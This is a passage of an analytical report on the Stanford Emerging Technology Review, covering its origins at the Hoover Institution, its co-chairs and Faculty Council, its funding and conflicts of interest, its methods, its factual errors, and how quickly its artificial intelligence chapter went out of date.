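# The Stanford Emerging Technology Review: Its Founding, Leadership, Funding and Methods

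## What the Review is and how it was founded

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR) is a recurring report in which Stanford University scientists and engineers explain ten fields of technology to American policymakers and business leaders. The current edition's fields range from artificial intelligence and biotechnology to quantum technologies and space. The name also covers the programme of briefings and courses around the report. The Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre, the School of Engineering and the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produce the Review together. In the foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the project's co-chairs call the report their "flagship product" and say the wider effort involves more than one hundred scholars from forty departments and research institutes. They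 want to change how decision makers learn about technology, so that the United States can benefit from new discoveries, limit the risks and keep its lead in innovation.

### The founding partners

The Hoover Institution belongs to Stanford University but has its own director, donors and board of overseers. Herbert Hoover, the future US president, founded it in 1919 as a collection of documents on war, and it grew into one of the country's best-known think tanks. Its *Engage with Hoover* page describes its business as policy ideas that promote economic prosperity, national security and democratic governance. It has a conservative reputation. Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*, which covered a press day the Review's leaders held in December 2023, called Hoover the "mainstream-conservative think tank leading the effort".

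Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs Hoover, asked the journalists that day what kind of world people would live in if an authoritarian state such as China won the race for the most important technologies. She said regulation had a role, but warned against regulating too soon and against limits that adversaries would not accept for themselves. The Review makes no policy recommendations, but its leaders already had a view of what technology policy should achieve.

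The School of Engineering, which turned 100 in 2025, supplied the scientists. The co-chairs' foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (2025) marks the centenary with a short list of Stanford discoveries, including the klystron, a 1930s microwave amplifier that enabled radar and early satellite communications, and optogenetics, a 2005 technique for controlling neurons with light.

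In remarks reported in The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022), Rice said Hoover knew how to get ideas to policymakers but needed the engineers to explain the technology. "We don't have the expertise at Hoover" to explain what is happening in nanotechnology, she said, while Stanford had the leaders in that and the other fields involved. A year later, Jennifer Widom, the dean of the School of Engineering, said her faculty were eager to discuss the broader implications of their work, and that the Review gave them a way to reach lay audiences, especially people with high-stakes government jobs.

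Widom also argued that professors, unlike companies, can give an "impartial explanation of the technology" because they choose problems out of curiosity, according to the Hoover Institution's report of her remarks. But a professor who works from curiosity can still have a stake in a company in the same field. In their forewords, the co-chairs list Alphabet, Cisco, Nvidia and other companies founded by Stanford faculty, researchers and former students, and count this closeness to industry among the university's qualifications.

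### From Tech Track II to the announcement

The idea for the Review came out of Tech Track II, a series of symposiums that the Hoover Institution began in May 2019. Hoover invited dozens of scholars, entrepreneurs and defence experts to the first for two days of talks on the "often rocky relationship" between Silicon Valley and the US Department of Defense. It has held several more since. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, leads the series with Amy Zegart, a Hoover political scientist who studies intelligence and technology.

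The Hoover Institution keeps these conversations private, unclassified and off the record, so outsiders know more about who attended the symposium of 1 December 2021 than about what they said. A Pentagon readout on the institution's *News & Press* page lists General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then chief of staff of the Air Force, and Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, along with technologists and venture capitalists. Announcing the Review a year later, the institution wrote that the project was "born out of" this meeting, which had shown the need for one comprehensive resource on the policy consequences of research at Stanford.

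By then, Zegart was also running a Hoover working group on technology, economics and governance with John Taylor, a Stanford economist. According to the Hoover Institution, the group held its first public session in April 2021, on technology in national security strategy and the government's role in innovation. The speakers included John Chambers, a former chief executive of Cisco, and General David Goldfein, a retired Air Force chief of staff. The Stanford Daily credited the idea for the Review to both the group's work and the symposia. The two are hard to separate because Zegart was involved in both, and the Hoover Institution named the working group as host of the 2023 symposium.

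The founders also give a different account, which begins with a question they could not answer. In the foreword to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2023*, the co-chairs recalled that senior US officials had come to campus the year before and asked what they needed to know about emerging technologies at Stanford. Nobody had a good answer. The hosts gathered leading scholars for a day of briefings, which went well but was plainly not enough. They also discovered that many of the university's leading scientists and engineers did not know one another. "We did not know what we knew", the co-chairs wrote. At the launch of the first report, Zegart and Widom identified the visitor as Mark Warner, a US senator from Virginia.

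If "last year" in a foreword from November 2023 is meant literally, the visit took place in 2022, after the symposium and probably before the announcement. Both stories could then be true: the symposium may have revealed a need, and the visit may have shown how poorly placed Stanford was to meet it. All of this comes from the organisers. The symposium has the stronger claim to be the origin, because Hoover gave that account in writing in 2022, a year before Zegart and Widom told the Warner story at the launch.

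To turn the idea into a project, Rice brought the professors together, first at a series of lunches and then at a dinner at her house, Axios reported.

She announced the Review on 30 November 2022, at the reception for that year's Tech Track II symposium, and promised a first report for the autumn of 2023. Rice, Widom, Taylor and Zegart would be co-chairs, and Herbert Lin, a Hoover fellow in cyber policy, would run the work. By then Hoover had signed up nine professors, each responsible for one of the ten planned fields, and still needed someone for nuclear technologies.

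In 2022 Hoover described the planned Review as an annual summary of what Stanford's researchers had contributed to critical technologies over the past year. The finished report was instead a primer on the fields themselves, with chapters that begin from basic concepts. A primer is probably more useful to an official who needs to understand semiconductors and has no special interest in Stanford.

### The problem the founders named

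At the 2022 reception, Rice said that technology was changing rapidly in Silicon Valley and other centres, and that "there needs to be some translation" between that pace and the way Washington acts. When the first report came out, she described it in the Stanford School of Engineering's press release as "a translation of sorts" between Hoover's policy experts and Stanford's scientists.

Some of the intended audience agreed. General Brown, who came back for the 2022 symposium, told The Stanford Daily that he did not work in technology day to day and that "we don't know what we don't know". He estimated that about 80 per cent of the research and development that drives technology happens outside the Department of Defense. The war in Ukraine made the point more urgent that year. Michael Brown, a Hoover visiting fellow and one of the symposium's hosts, said familiar commercial products such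 as drones and the Starlink satellite service were making a difference on the battlefield.

In December 2023, Rice told the journalists that an earlier generation had brought policy experts and scientists together to navigate the dangers of the nuclear era, and that the present explosion of technologies called for "that kind of teaming". The comparison fits the method better than the circumstances. Governments owned nuclear weapons and employed many of the people who understood them. If General Brown's estimate is roughly right, companies and universities that officials do not control now hold much of what those officials need to know. The audience is also wider, because the co-chairs' definition of a policymaker includes state and local governments, investors and corporate leaders.

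In the 2023 foreword, the co-chairs wrote that government leaders often lack the expertise to follow scientific developments, and that technologists lack the policy knowledge to build security and safety into their products from the start. They also offered a few findings that might surprise a non-expert, including that a 72-hour supply of backup energy for the whole world would take two hundred years of lithium-ion battery production.

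The co-chairs also noted that federal spending on research and development had fallen from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 per cent in 2016, and that two-thirds of the people who earned doctorates in artificial intelligence at US universities in 2020 had gone into industry. They feared that talent was leaving the universities, whose basic research later products depend on. Taylor, who signed that foreword, sounded less worried when he told The Stanford Daily that he did not immediately see a growing disconnect between academia and the outside world, and that "there's more connectivity than people realize".

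Since then, the foreword has come to argue for funding university research as well as for teaching officials about technology. In 2023 the co-chairs listed four observations that guided their work, beginning with policymakers' need for better resources. The 2025 and 2026 forewords omit that one and keep the other three, which concern American leadership in innovation, the risk to universities and the value of Stanford's vantage point. By 2026 the passage on universities was by far the longest.

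### The first edition and its date

The first report was 157 pages long. According to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023), 75 faculty members from five of Stanford's seven schools and 11 of its 15 independent institutes contributed to the discussions behind it. In the foreword, the co-chairs write instead that postdoctoral scholars and undergraduate assistants conducted 75 interviews over a year with faculty from thirty departments. Both figures probably refer to the same interviews, in which case most of those professors contributed by answering questions rather than writing chapters.

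Stanford's president, Richard Saller, opened the launch event on campus. Widom and Zegart described how the project began, and professors of robotics and materials science gave short talks on their fields. The main conversation was between Rice and Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist and co-founder of Netscape, who had just published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it he attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that society should delay or resist a technology while its effects are unknown or in dispute. On stage he gave nuclear power as his example, recalling President Nixon's unmet goal of one thousand plants by 2000. He granted that people can misuse technology but did not think this should halt progress. Zegart worried about what a divided society that "doesn't believe in truth" might do with powerful tools.

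Hoover has since given conflicting dates for these events. *New Senior Fellows*, a page in the web version of its 2024 annual report, dates the initiative's launch to October 2023 and the conversation with Andreessen to 15 November. The printed *Hoover 2024 Annual Report* (2024) gives only "fall 2023". According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's own event page, the event took place on Tuesday 14 November 2023, from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m. *The 2023 Stanford Emerging Technology Review is Published* (2023), a notice posted that day by SLAB, a Stanford space laboratory, gives the same date.

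On the same two pages, SLAB announced that afternoon's event as the unveiling of the first edition, and the organisers wrote that it marked the report's release to the Stanford and Silicon Valley community. So 14 November 2023 is the best date for both the report and the event. The October date may be that of an earlier step, such as work on the website, since the main picture on Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is in a folder dated October 2023. It may also be a mistake, like the 15th.

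### Later editions

The co-chairs promised in 2023 to update the report every year, but they missed the first update. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review team explains on its website that it postponed production until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025. The delay was sensible enough for a report meant for federal officials, since many of them leave when a new president takes office. The 2026 edition, which the co-chairs call the "third annual report", is therefore the third in four calendar years.

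The second edition debuted in Washington on 25 February 2025, according to the Hoover Institution, and the third followed on 28 January 2026. The Hoover Institution named HAI as a partner in the third edition, alongside itself and the School of Engineering. The co-chairs called the Review the "first-ever collaboration" among the three, a phrase they had used a year earlier for Hoover and the School of Engineering alone.

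The 2023 foreword already lists HAI as one of three collaborators. On the day of the first release, the Hoover Institution also published an essay by the co-chairs that repeats much of the foreword almost word for word but omits HAI from the matching sentence. HAI therefore had some part in the project at the beginning, or at least the co-chairs expected it to, but they and Hoover have consistently presented it as a partner only since the 2026 edition. They don't explain the change in any of these texts.

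Stanford has not announced a 2027 edition. In mid-September 2026, the Review's website listed technology pages only for 2023, 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence about whether there will be a 2027 edition, because Hoover issued its press releases for the last two editions when the reports were already available, shortly before their Washington debuts in February and January.

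## Who runs the Review and who pays for it

Any future edition will depend heavily on the Hoover Institution, because it employs most of the people who run the Review. The three co-chairs, the director and the managing editor signed the acknowledgments of the 2026 edition. Four of the five have posts at Hoover, and the fifth is Jennifer Widom, the engineering dean. Professors from across Stanford lead the work on each field, but half of them now also have a Hoover appointment. It is harder to tell who pays for the Review, because the five thanked many people in the acknowledgments but no funder.

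### The co-chairs and editors

Rice, Widom and Zegart remain co-chairs. The fourth original co-chair, John Taylor, was the only economist in the group. Stanford University does not list him on the leadership pages of the 2026 edition and gives no reason there for the change.

Rice has worked in both academia and government, which the Review tries to connect. She was Stanford's provost from 1993 to 1999, then national security adviser and secretary of state under President George W. Bush. She was still Hoover's director in late November 2026, according to *Inside Hoover's 2026 Fall Retreat* (2026), the Hoover Institution's account of an event for its supporters.

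Widom is a computer scientist who studies how to manage unusual kinds of data, such as continuous streams and uncertain records. She became dean in March 2017, and the Stanford School of Engineering's *Dean's Office* page still listed her in May 2026. Stanford does not appear to have named a successor since. When the Review began, The Stanford Daily described her job there as leading the engineering professors who contribute.

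Zegart is probably the co-chair closest to the daily work, because she leads the Hoover programme that houses the Review. She is also an associate director of HAI, so she holds posts at two of the three partner institutions. Some descriptions call her the Review's faculty director, but its own reports call her a co-chair, as did Axios in 2023.

Herbert Lin, the director and editor in chief, trained as a physicist and has spent much of his career explaining technology to the government. According to the Hoover Institution's *Technology Policy Accelerator* page, he worked for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990. He then spent 24 years at the National Research Council, which assembles panels of experts to advise the government, and directed its major studies of information technology and public policy.

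Martin Giles, the managing editor, previously wrote and edited for *The Economist* and *MIT Technology Review*. He later became the first editorial director of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that finds technology for the CIA and other intelligence agencies.

The SETR fellows, mostly early-career researchers, work below the editors. The Review's website lists 18 fellows for 2023–24 and 14 for 2024–25, of whom eight served in both years. Five of the 2023–24 fellows worked on biotechnology and none on artificial intelligence, which had one fellow the following year. The website also lists 11 student research assistants.

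### The Technology Policy Accelerator

Hoover now runs the Review from its Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA), which was new in 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Zegart leads the TPA and Giles is its executive director, so they oversee both the Review and the TPA's other projects.

The Hoover Institution lists the Review first among the TPA's initiatives. The others include projects on defence innovation, biotechnology strategy and space policy, as well as the Tech Track II symposiums.

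Some of these projects recommend policy, which the Review avoids doing. Dan Berkenstock, who founded the satellite company Skybox Imaging and sold it to Google for $500 million, offers policy recommendations on space through the TPA. Zegart has said that the programme as a whole "isn't just about analysis" but "about action". But in the Review's foreword, she and the other co-chairs describe its mission as "informing, not advocating". A small team can do both kinds of work if it labels them clearly, though an official who meets Zegart or Giles may not know whether they are informing or advocating.

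### The Faculty Council

The professors responsible for the ten fields form the Faculty Council. According to the Hoover Institution, the 2022 plan was for members to hold regular discussions with experts, collect feedback on the accuracy of the articles before publication, and help brief people in government, industry and universities.

The table compares the professors whom Hoover announced in 2022 with the council in the 2026 edition. The last column gives any post at Hoover.

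| Field in 2026 | Announced in 2022 | 2026 edition | Hoover post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Fei-Fei Li | Fei-Fei Li | None listed |
| Biotechnology and synthetic biology | Drew Endy | Drew Endy | Science fellow |
| Cryptography and computer security | Dan Boneh | Dan Boneh | None listed |
| Energy technologies | Yi Cui | Steven Koonin | Senior fellow |
| Materials science | Zhenan Bao | Zhenan Bao | None listed |
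| Neuroscience | Kang Shen | Kang Shen | None listed |
| Quantum technologies | Not a separate field | Jon Simon | None listed |
| Robotics | Allison Okamura | Allison Okamura | Joint senior fellow |
| Semiconductors | Mark Horowitz | Mark Horowitz | Joint senior fellow |
| Space | Simone D'Amico | Simone D'Amico | Science fellow |

Eight of the nine professors from 2022 are still with the Review, including some of the best-known people in their fields. Li co-founded HAI and works on computer vision, Bao develops electronic skin that could restore a sense of touch, and D'Amico leads four satellite projects for NASA and the National Science Foundation.

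Simon joined because the co-chairs gave quantum technologies their own chapter in 2026. He is a physicist who studies matter made of light and how to use it in quantum computers. The new chapter replaced one on lasers. Siegfried Glenzer, a professor of photon science who served on the council in an earlier year, presumably led the laser chapter.

The faculty member responsible for energy has changed more than once. Hoover's list of everyone who has served on the council includes Cui, Koonin and Sally Benson, a professor of energy science and engineering. The Review's website lists Benson as a council member and Cui and Koonin as "affiliated faculty". That page still lists Taylor as a co-chair, and its latest group of fellows is from 2024–25, so it probably shows the team behind the 2025 edition. The 2026 report is the better guide to who holds each post now.

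Koonin came to Hoover in 2024 from New York University. He had earlier spent five years as chief scientist at BP, working on renewable energy, and then served as undersecretary for science in President Obama's Department of Energy. In his bestselling book *Unsettled* (2021), he questions how much climate science has established.

The fellow assigned to the field in 2024–25 worked on "Sustainable Energy Technologies". The 2026 chapter is called "Energy Technologies", and one of its main points is that the United States has moved from climate urgency to "energy dominance". Federal policy changed in 2025, and any professor would have had to report that. The chapter also describes many clean technologies as available and increasingly affordable, though it warns that building them out will take decades. The change of title is therefore weak evidence of Koonin's influence. But the choice of a professor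 to lead a field probably affects what officials read about it more than the Review's outside advisers do.

### Hoover's science fellows

A science fellowship gives a working scientist a place at Hoover alongside a main job elsewhere at Stanford. D'Amico, Endy, Russ Altman and Norbert Holtkamp all hold one. Altman is a bioengineer who belongs to the TPA but not to the council, and Holtkamp is a particle physicist on the Review's Advisory Board. Hoover describes the Review as a project that brings these fellows together with other Hoover scholars and Stanford's engineers.

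Okamura was also a science fellow when the 2026 edition went to press, and Horowitz's biography in that edition lists no Hoover post. The Hoover Institution now lists both as joint senior fellows, a post it shares with another part of the university. Unlike them, Koonin works mainly for Hoover.

Half of the council's members now have some affiliation with Hoover, so the two sides of the partnership are less separate than they were in 2022. This helps a project that needs scientists to spend time on policy. Endy, for example, also leads Hoover's work on biotechnology strategy.

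It also brings the scientists closer to an institution with clear views on some of the subjects they explain. Rice had already warned against regulating too soon, and at a Hoover event in September 2024 she said that a desire to keep the rules "light and flexible" was common to all the institution's discussions of artificial intelligence. A fellowship does not oblige a professor to agree with her, but a reader who disagrees with Hoover about regulation may reasonably want to know which authors work there.

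### The Advisory Board

The Advisory Board has 11 members, including all eight people on the first list Hoover published, in 2022. The other three are Holtkamp, the investor Mary Meeker and the banker Peter Scher. They may also have been on the board from the start, since that list ended with "among others".

Several members have served in government. Robert Gates was secretary of defence and, before that, head of the CIA. Sue Gordon was the second-ranking official in the office that oversees American intelligence. Jerry McNerney, a mathematician, represented a California district in Congress for 16 years. He now sits in the state senate and advises a law firm.

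The academics on the board include Steven Chu, a physicist and former energy secretary; Holtkamp; Lloyd Minor, the dean of Stanford's medical school; and John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of the university. Hennessy also chairs Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to his biography in the 2026 edition.

The members from business are Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade; Thomas Siebel, chairman of the software company C3 AI; Meeker, a partner at the investment firm BOND; and Scher, a vice chairman of JPMorgan Chase. Schmidt also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works to strengthen America's position in artificial intelligence.

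The co-chairs and editors thank the board in the acknowledgments for advice on dealing with policymakers and the policy process. Its members are well suited to giving that advice, but less suited to telling the Review what the public might want to know about these technologies, because none of their biographies shows a career in a trade union, a consumer group or a civil liberties organisation.

### What is known about the money

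In the 2026 edition, the co-chairs and editors thank the professors, fellows, advisers, staff and the Hoover Press, but they do not name a donor or give a budget. Hoover must bear some of the cost, since Lin, Giles and the senior research assistant, Emerson Johnston, all work there and its press produced the report. The project also uses the time of many professors who work mainly for other parts of Stanford, and the report does not estimate what that time costs.

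The Hoover Institution as a whole spent $130.0 million in the year to 31 August 2025, including $79.5 million on research. Pay for scholars and staff made up more than 70 per cent of its operating budget. Its financial summary has no separate figure for the Review.

Hoover's operating revenue that year was $111.4 million. About 91 per cent of it came from gifts that Hoover could spend immediately ($54.0 million) and the annual payout from its endowment ($47.4 million). Stanford contributed $5.0 million to help with the library, archives and utilities. Hoover covered the rest of its spending with reserves and money from earlier years.

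Donors restricted $24.4 million of the year's expendable gifts to particular purposes and left Hoover free to spend the other $29.6 million as it chose. A donor who pays for one project can decline to renew the gift if the project disappoints, while a general donor has less influence over any single report. Hoover's accounts do not show which kind of money pays for the Review.

Hoover also uses the report to raise money. People who asked for a copy of the 2025 edition reached a page where Hoover thanked them and invited a tax-deductible gift. Hoover said donations would support its research into emerging technologies and its policy analysis, a much wider purpose than the Review.

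The one large outside grant to the TPA is for projects other than the Review. Soon after the 2026 edition came out, the Hoover Institution announced $2.5 million from the Hewlett Foundation, a large American charity, to start the Tech Futures Lab and support Tech Track II. The lab will use scenarios and war games to look for technological surprises that could put the United States at a disadvantage.

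Hoover says the lab will "complement and build on" the Review, so the grant should not count as funding for the report. The grant does pay for other work by the same people, because Zegart and Lin lead the lab together.

### Donors, companies and the text

Siebel and Meeker sit on both the Review's Advisory Board and Hoover's Board of Overseers. The Board of Overseers has well over a hundred members, and Hoover includes its meetings among its events for major donors. Two seats on a board that large do not give anyone control of a report. Siebel has the closer connection because Horowitz and Okamura both hold Hoover fellowships named after him. Lin's fellowship is named after another overseer, Hank Holland. Fellowship names like these usually mark a donor's gift.

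Named posts are common in American universities, and Hoover has also given the Siebel title to Eugene Volokh, who is not on the council. The arrangement is unusual only because Siebel has so many connections to the Review. He advises it, helps oversee the institution that runs it, has his name on the posts of two professors who lead its chapters, and chairs a company in one of the fields it covers.

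Some of the Review's leaders have business ties. Zegart is on the board of Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, a defence contractor, and the report covers the military uses of robots and space. D'Amico advises four space start-ups. Okamura has advised robotics companies, and Horowitz helped start Rambus, which designs technology for computer memory.

Such ties could affect the report without anyone asking for a change. A professor who advises a company may choose its technology as an example because it is the one they know best. An adviser who invests in artificial intelligence may see the drawbacks of regulation more clearly than the harms it would prevent. But people who have built companies often know things about manufacturing, customers and costs that laboratory scientists do not, and this knowledge makes a report more useful to policymakers.

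The co-chairs publish some safeguards. They rule out recommendations and call the report "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford", with which some contributors may disagree. They also print biographies of the leaders, council members and advisers. On its fundraising page, Hoover promises "independent scholarship, free from political pressure", a promise that does not cover pressure from donors or companies.

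The biographies in the 2026 edition give the main business posts of Hennessy, Meeker, Scher and Siebel, but leave out Zegart's seat at Kratos, D'Amico's start-ups, Okamura's advisory work and Horowitz's part in founding Rambus. They call Gordon an "independent director" without naming a company, while the Review's website lists her as a director of CACI International, another defence contractor. They also don't mention that Siebel and Meeker are Hoover overseers. Most of this information is on Hoover's website or in its annual report, so the institution is not hiding it, but a page of disclosures at the back of the Review would save readers from having to search for it.

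None of these documents contains evidence that a donor, adviser or company changed the text. Parts of the foreword would be awkward for the technology companies with ties to the board. The co-chairs warn that commercial interests are likely to skew artificial intelligence research and that outsiders will find it harder to examine the leading companies' models for weaknesses.

The text fits the interests of Stanford itself more closely. The foreword argues for funding university research, the chapter summaries for energy and quantum technologies call for sustained research funding, and the one for materials science calls for new ways to provide it. The professors are describing a policy that would benefit their own laboratories, though they may well be right, and many scientists with no connection to Stanford would agree with them.

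## How the report is made and why it gives no recommendations

Each edition begins with the choice of ten fields. Professors then give seminars, junior researchers interview other faculty and draft text, and students check the facts before the Hoover Press publishes the report. The co-chairs promise that it will contain no policy recommendations. They and their contributors make none on disputed questions such as encryption, but come close to making them when they write about research funding, immigration and competition with China.

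### Choosing the ten fields

In the introduction to the 2026 edition, the editors say they consulted lists of key technologies from government, industry, universities and think tanks, and talked to scientists and engineers at Stanford and elsewhere. According to the executive summary, the ten fields draw on "deep expertise at Stanford" and cover many of the technologies that the White House and other departments consider critical.

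Many more than ten fields would meet these criteria. The co-chairs say that the ten-field limit imposes discipline on what they cover, but they do not say which candidates they rejected. The editors put the chapters in alphabetical order and do not claim that any field matters more than another.

The list of chapters has changed little. Seven have had the same title in every edition: artificial intelligence, biotechnology and synthetic biology, materials science, neuroscience, robotics, semiconductors, and space. The table shows the other chapters.

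| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Cryptography | Cryptography and Computer Security |
| Sustainable Energy Technologies | Sustainable Energy Technologies | Energy Technologies |
| Nuclear Technologies | Lasers | Quantum Technologies |

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the co-chairs write that eight of the ten chapters are the same in all three editions. But the 2023 contents page lists nine subjects that also appear in both later editions. The co-chairs may have subtracted one chapter for each of the two changes, although both changes affected the same place in the list. Or they may have left out energy, which absorbed nuclear power in 2025, though they evidently count it as unchanged between 2025 and 2026.

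The review's 2025 edition had no chapter on quantum computing. In the foreword, the co-chairs explained that they had put it with semiconductors to emphasise that even quantum breakthroughs would leave many important computing needs unmet. A year later they gave quantum technologies a chapter, citing "so much current interest in and concern about" the field. The chapter takes up about 26 pages, while no other field has more than 18. The editors say it needed the space because the science is hard to grasp.

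The change made sense for a reference work aimed at officials, who were asking about quantum computers. It is harder to reconcile with the editors' warning, later in the same edition, against "frontier bias", the mistaken belief that only the newest technologies can transform society. They add that most requests for briefings have been about whatever is newest.

The co-chairs dropped the laser chapter because they now see lasers as "more of an enabling technology", and the report now covers them in a one-page sidebar. The same reasoning would also apply to materials science, which the editors describe as a foundation for robotics, space, energy and synthetic biology, but that field still has its own chapter.

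### From seminar to printed report

Each member of the Faculty Council gives a seminar on leading-edge work in their field. Other professors from inside and outside the discipline comment, and the audience includes members of the Advisory Board. Postdoctoral scholars and undergraduate assistants, more than a dozen of them for the 2026 edition, also interview faculty across the university and prepare background material.

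It is less clear who writes the chapters. In the foreword, the co-chairs credit the junior researchers with background material, but in the acknowledgments they and the editors thank both faculty and SETR fellows for "crafting entire chapters", partly from their own research. The artificial intelligence chapter lists three contributors: Fei-Fei Li, the council member for the field; Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics and computer science; and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student and SETR fellow. The list does not show how they divided the work.

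Staff and undergraduate assistants then check the facts and track down references, and the Hoover Press turns the manuscript into the finished report.

The checkers missed a few errors in the 2026 edition. The co-chairs write that China first overtook the United States in the Nature Index, a measure of publications in leading science journals, in 2024, but they cite a May 2023 article that reports this in its headline. The 2025 foreword contains the same mistake. The artificial intelligence chapter dates the launch of the White House's AI Action Plan to August 2025 but cites an announcement from 23 July. The biotechnology chapter's passage on "mirror life" describes all known DNA as left-handed. DNA in nature is usually a right-handed helix, so the passage has natural and mirror DNA reversed.

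These are small mistakes in a report of more than 220 pages, but almost any biologist reading the chapter for the first time would have caught the one about DNA. The co-chairs and editors do not mention any review by scientists outside Stanford. Lin, the editor in chief, is familiar with outside review because he used to work for the National Research Council, which sends its reports to independent reviewers before publishing them.

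### The shape of the report

In 2023 and 2025, each chapter had three parts: the basics of the field, recent developments, and a view "over the horizon" that also covered policy. In 2026 the editors moved policy into a fourth part. This is an improvement for a report meant to inform, because readers can more easily see where the science ends and the policy begins. Each chapter also opens with three takeaways. The executive summary, which may be all a busy official reads, repeats all thirty.

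The last two chapters discuss the fields together. Chapter 11 covers fifteen themes, including the "valley of death", the period when an invention works but still costs too much to attract enough customers. Research grants usually stop once a technology has proved feasible, so a company may run out of money before it can produce enough to bring the price down. In the same chapter, the editors illustrate frontier bias with the war in Ukraine, where commercial drones have had a large effect, and the dangers of hype with the 1989 claims about cold fusion.

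Chapter 12 applies each of the ten fields to five areas of policy: economic growth, national security, the environment and energy, health, and civil society. The grid helps an official who starts from a problem and wants to know which technologies bear on it. But the editors must also fill all fifty boxes, even when a field has little obvious bearing on a policy area. The neuroscience entry under environmental sustainability, for example, reports that brain scans have found evidence that people tend to favour short-term gains over long-term rewards.

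### The artificial intelligence chapter

Stanford University's 2026 chapter on artificial intelligence has three takeaways. The first is that AI is a foundational technology that could transform societies, much as electricity did. The second is that even the most advanced models fail unpredictably and are open to cyberattack. The third is that nations are competing to shape the global rules.

The contributors begin with machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data instead of following explicit instructions. They use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to give a sense of scale. They cite estimates that it was trained on about ten trillion words, or 100 million books, and that training ran for about 100 days on some 25,000 specialised chips costing $10,000 each and used as much electricity as 4,500 average American homes do in a year. They explain a language model's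 output by noting that "thank you" is far more common than "thank zebras", so a model drafting a thank-you note will almost never produce the second.

They then list seven limitations and risks, several with evidence: poor explanations, bias, vulnerability to attack, deepfakes, loss of privacy, excessive trust and invented facts. In one study, programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. In September 2024, a Stanford professor asked a model for ten of her publications and got five real ones and five invented ones. When she objected, the model made up two more. The contributors also note that deepfakes did not disrupt the 2024 American elections as much as people had expected.

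All seven are weaknesses or misuses of systems that already exist. Stanford mentions a "substantial debate" among experts over whether AI poses a long-term existential risk to humans on its page about the 2026 fields, but the contributors do not discuss it in the chapter. This is a serious gap in a primer for policymakers, who will meet the argument often and need help judging it.

The section on governance is mostly descriptive. It covers the Trump administration's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, new laws in Colorado, Texas and California, the European Union's AI Act, and the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The contributors give both sides of the friction between state and federal rules. Supporters of state rules see the states as places to test policy, while critics fear that differing requirements hamper interstate trade.

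The report discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, under "Over the Horizon", its heading for developments likely to become important in the near future. The contributors acknowledged that businesses already used agents for customer service and invoices, but saw "major limitations". They thought agents could not hold enough text in memory at once for many tasks with several steps. An agent could also drift from its original goal, repeat the same actions endlessly, or use up its computing resources. Most agents could not yet work smoothly with one another or with outside systems, though a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 was helping.

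### How quickly the chapter aged

According to the copyright page, the 2026 edition is updated through December 2025, but much of the AI chapter is older. The contributors date their discussion of copyright to September 2025 and end it with a judge's preliminary approval that month of a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and publishers. The chapter was about four months old when the edition came out in January 2026, and more than a year old by December 2026.

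The passage on agents has become outdated. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that a scientist who knew of similar unpublished work thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested. Even with human guidance, a search by hundreds of agents lasting most of a day goes well beyond handling customer service and invoices.

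The chapter's account of regulation went out of date just as quickly. It describes federal policy as mainly removing restrictions and promoting American AI. But in June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The title of an October 2026 Lawfare article calls the result a *New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In Europe, an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

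Other parts of the chapter are still current. The contributors wrote that AI systems generally cannot explain their reasoning, and researchers still cannot fully explain it for them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that his team was turning to safety work with quicker results. The definitions and most of the listed risks are also still useful. In late 2026, an official could rely on the chapter to learn what a foundation model is, but would need a newer source for what agents can do and which rules apply.

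### The rule and the reasons for it

In their first foreword, published by Stanford University (2023), the co-chairs promised "no specific policy recommendations", and they have repeated the promise in each edition since. They first explained that Washington is "littered with reports" whose recommendations people forgot or events overtook, and that they wanted a reference work that would serve successive generations of policymakers. In 2025 they added that opinions are plentiful but expert insights are not, and described their mission as "informing, not advocating".

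The second reason is the better one. Few institutions can bring together leading scientists in ten fields, and officials may not listen to those scientists if they suspect a sales pitch. The first reason is weaker because a report without recommendations can still become outdated, as the passages on agents and regulation show. Avoiding recommendations probably also helps the Review with officials who distrust Hoover's politics, although the co-chairs do not give this as a reason.

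The co-chairs allow for disagreement among the contributors and call the report only "a view from Stanford". In 2025 they called it the university's "best collective judgment" on the ten fields, and in 2026 they softened this to "an informed judgment". Individual members may advocate under their own names, and the co-chairs invite readers who want policy ideas to write to the team.

### Where the rule holds and where it strains

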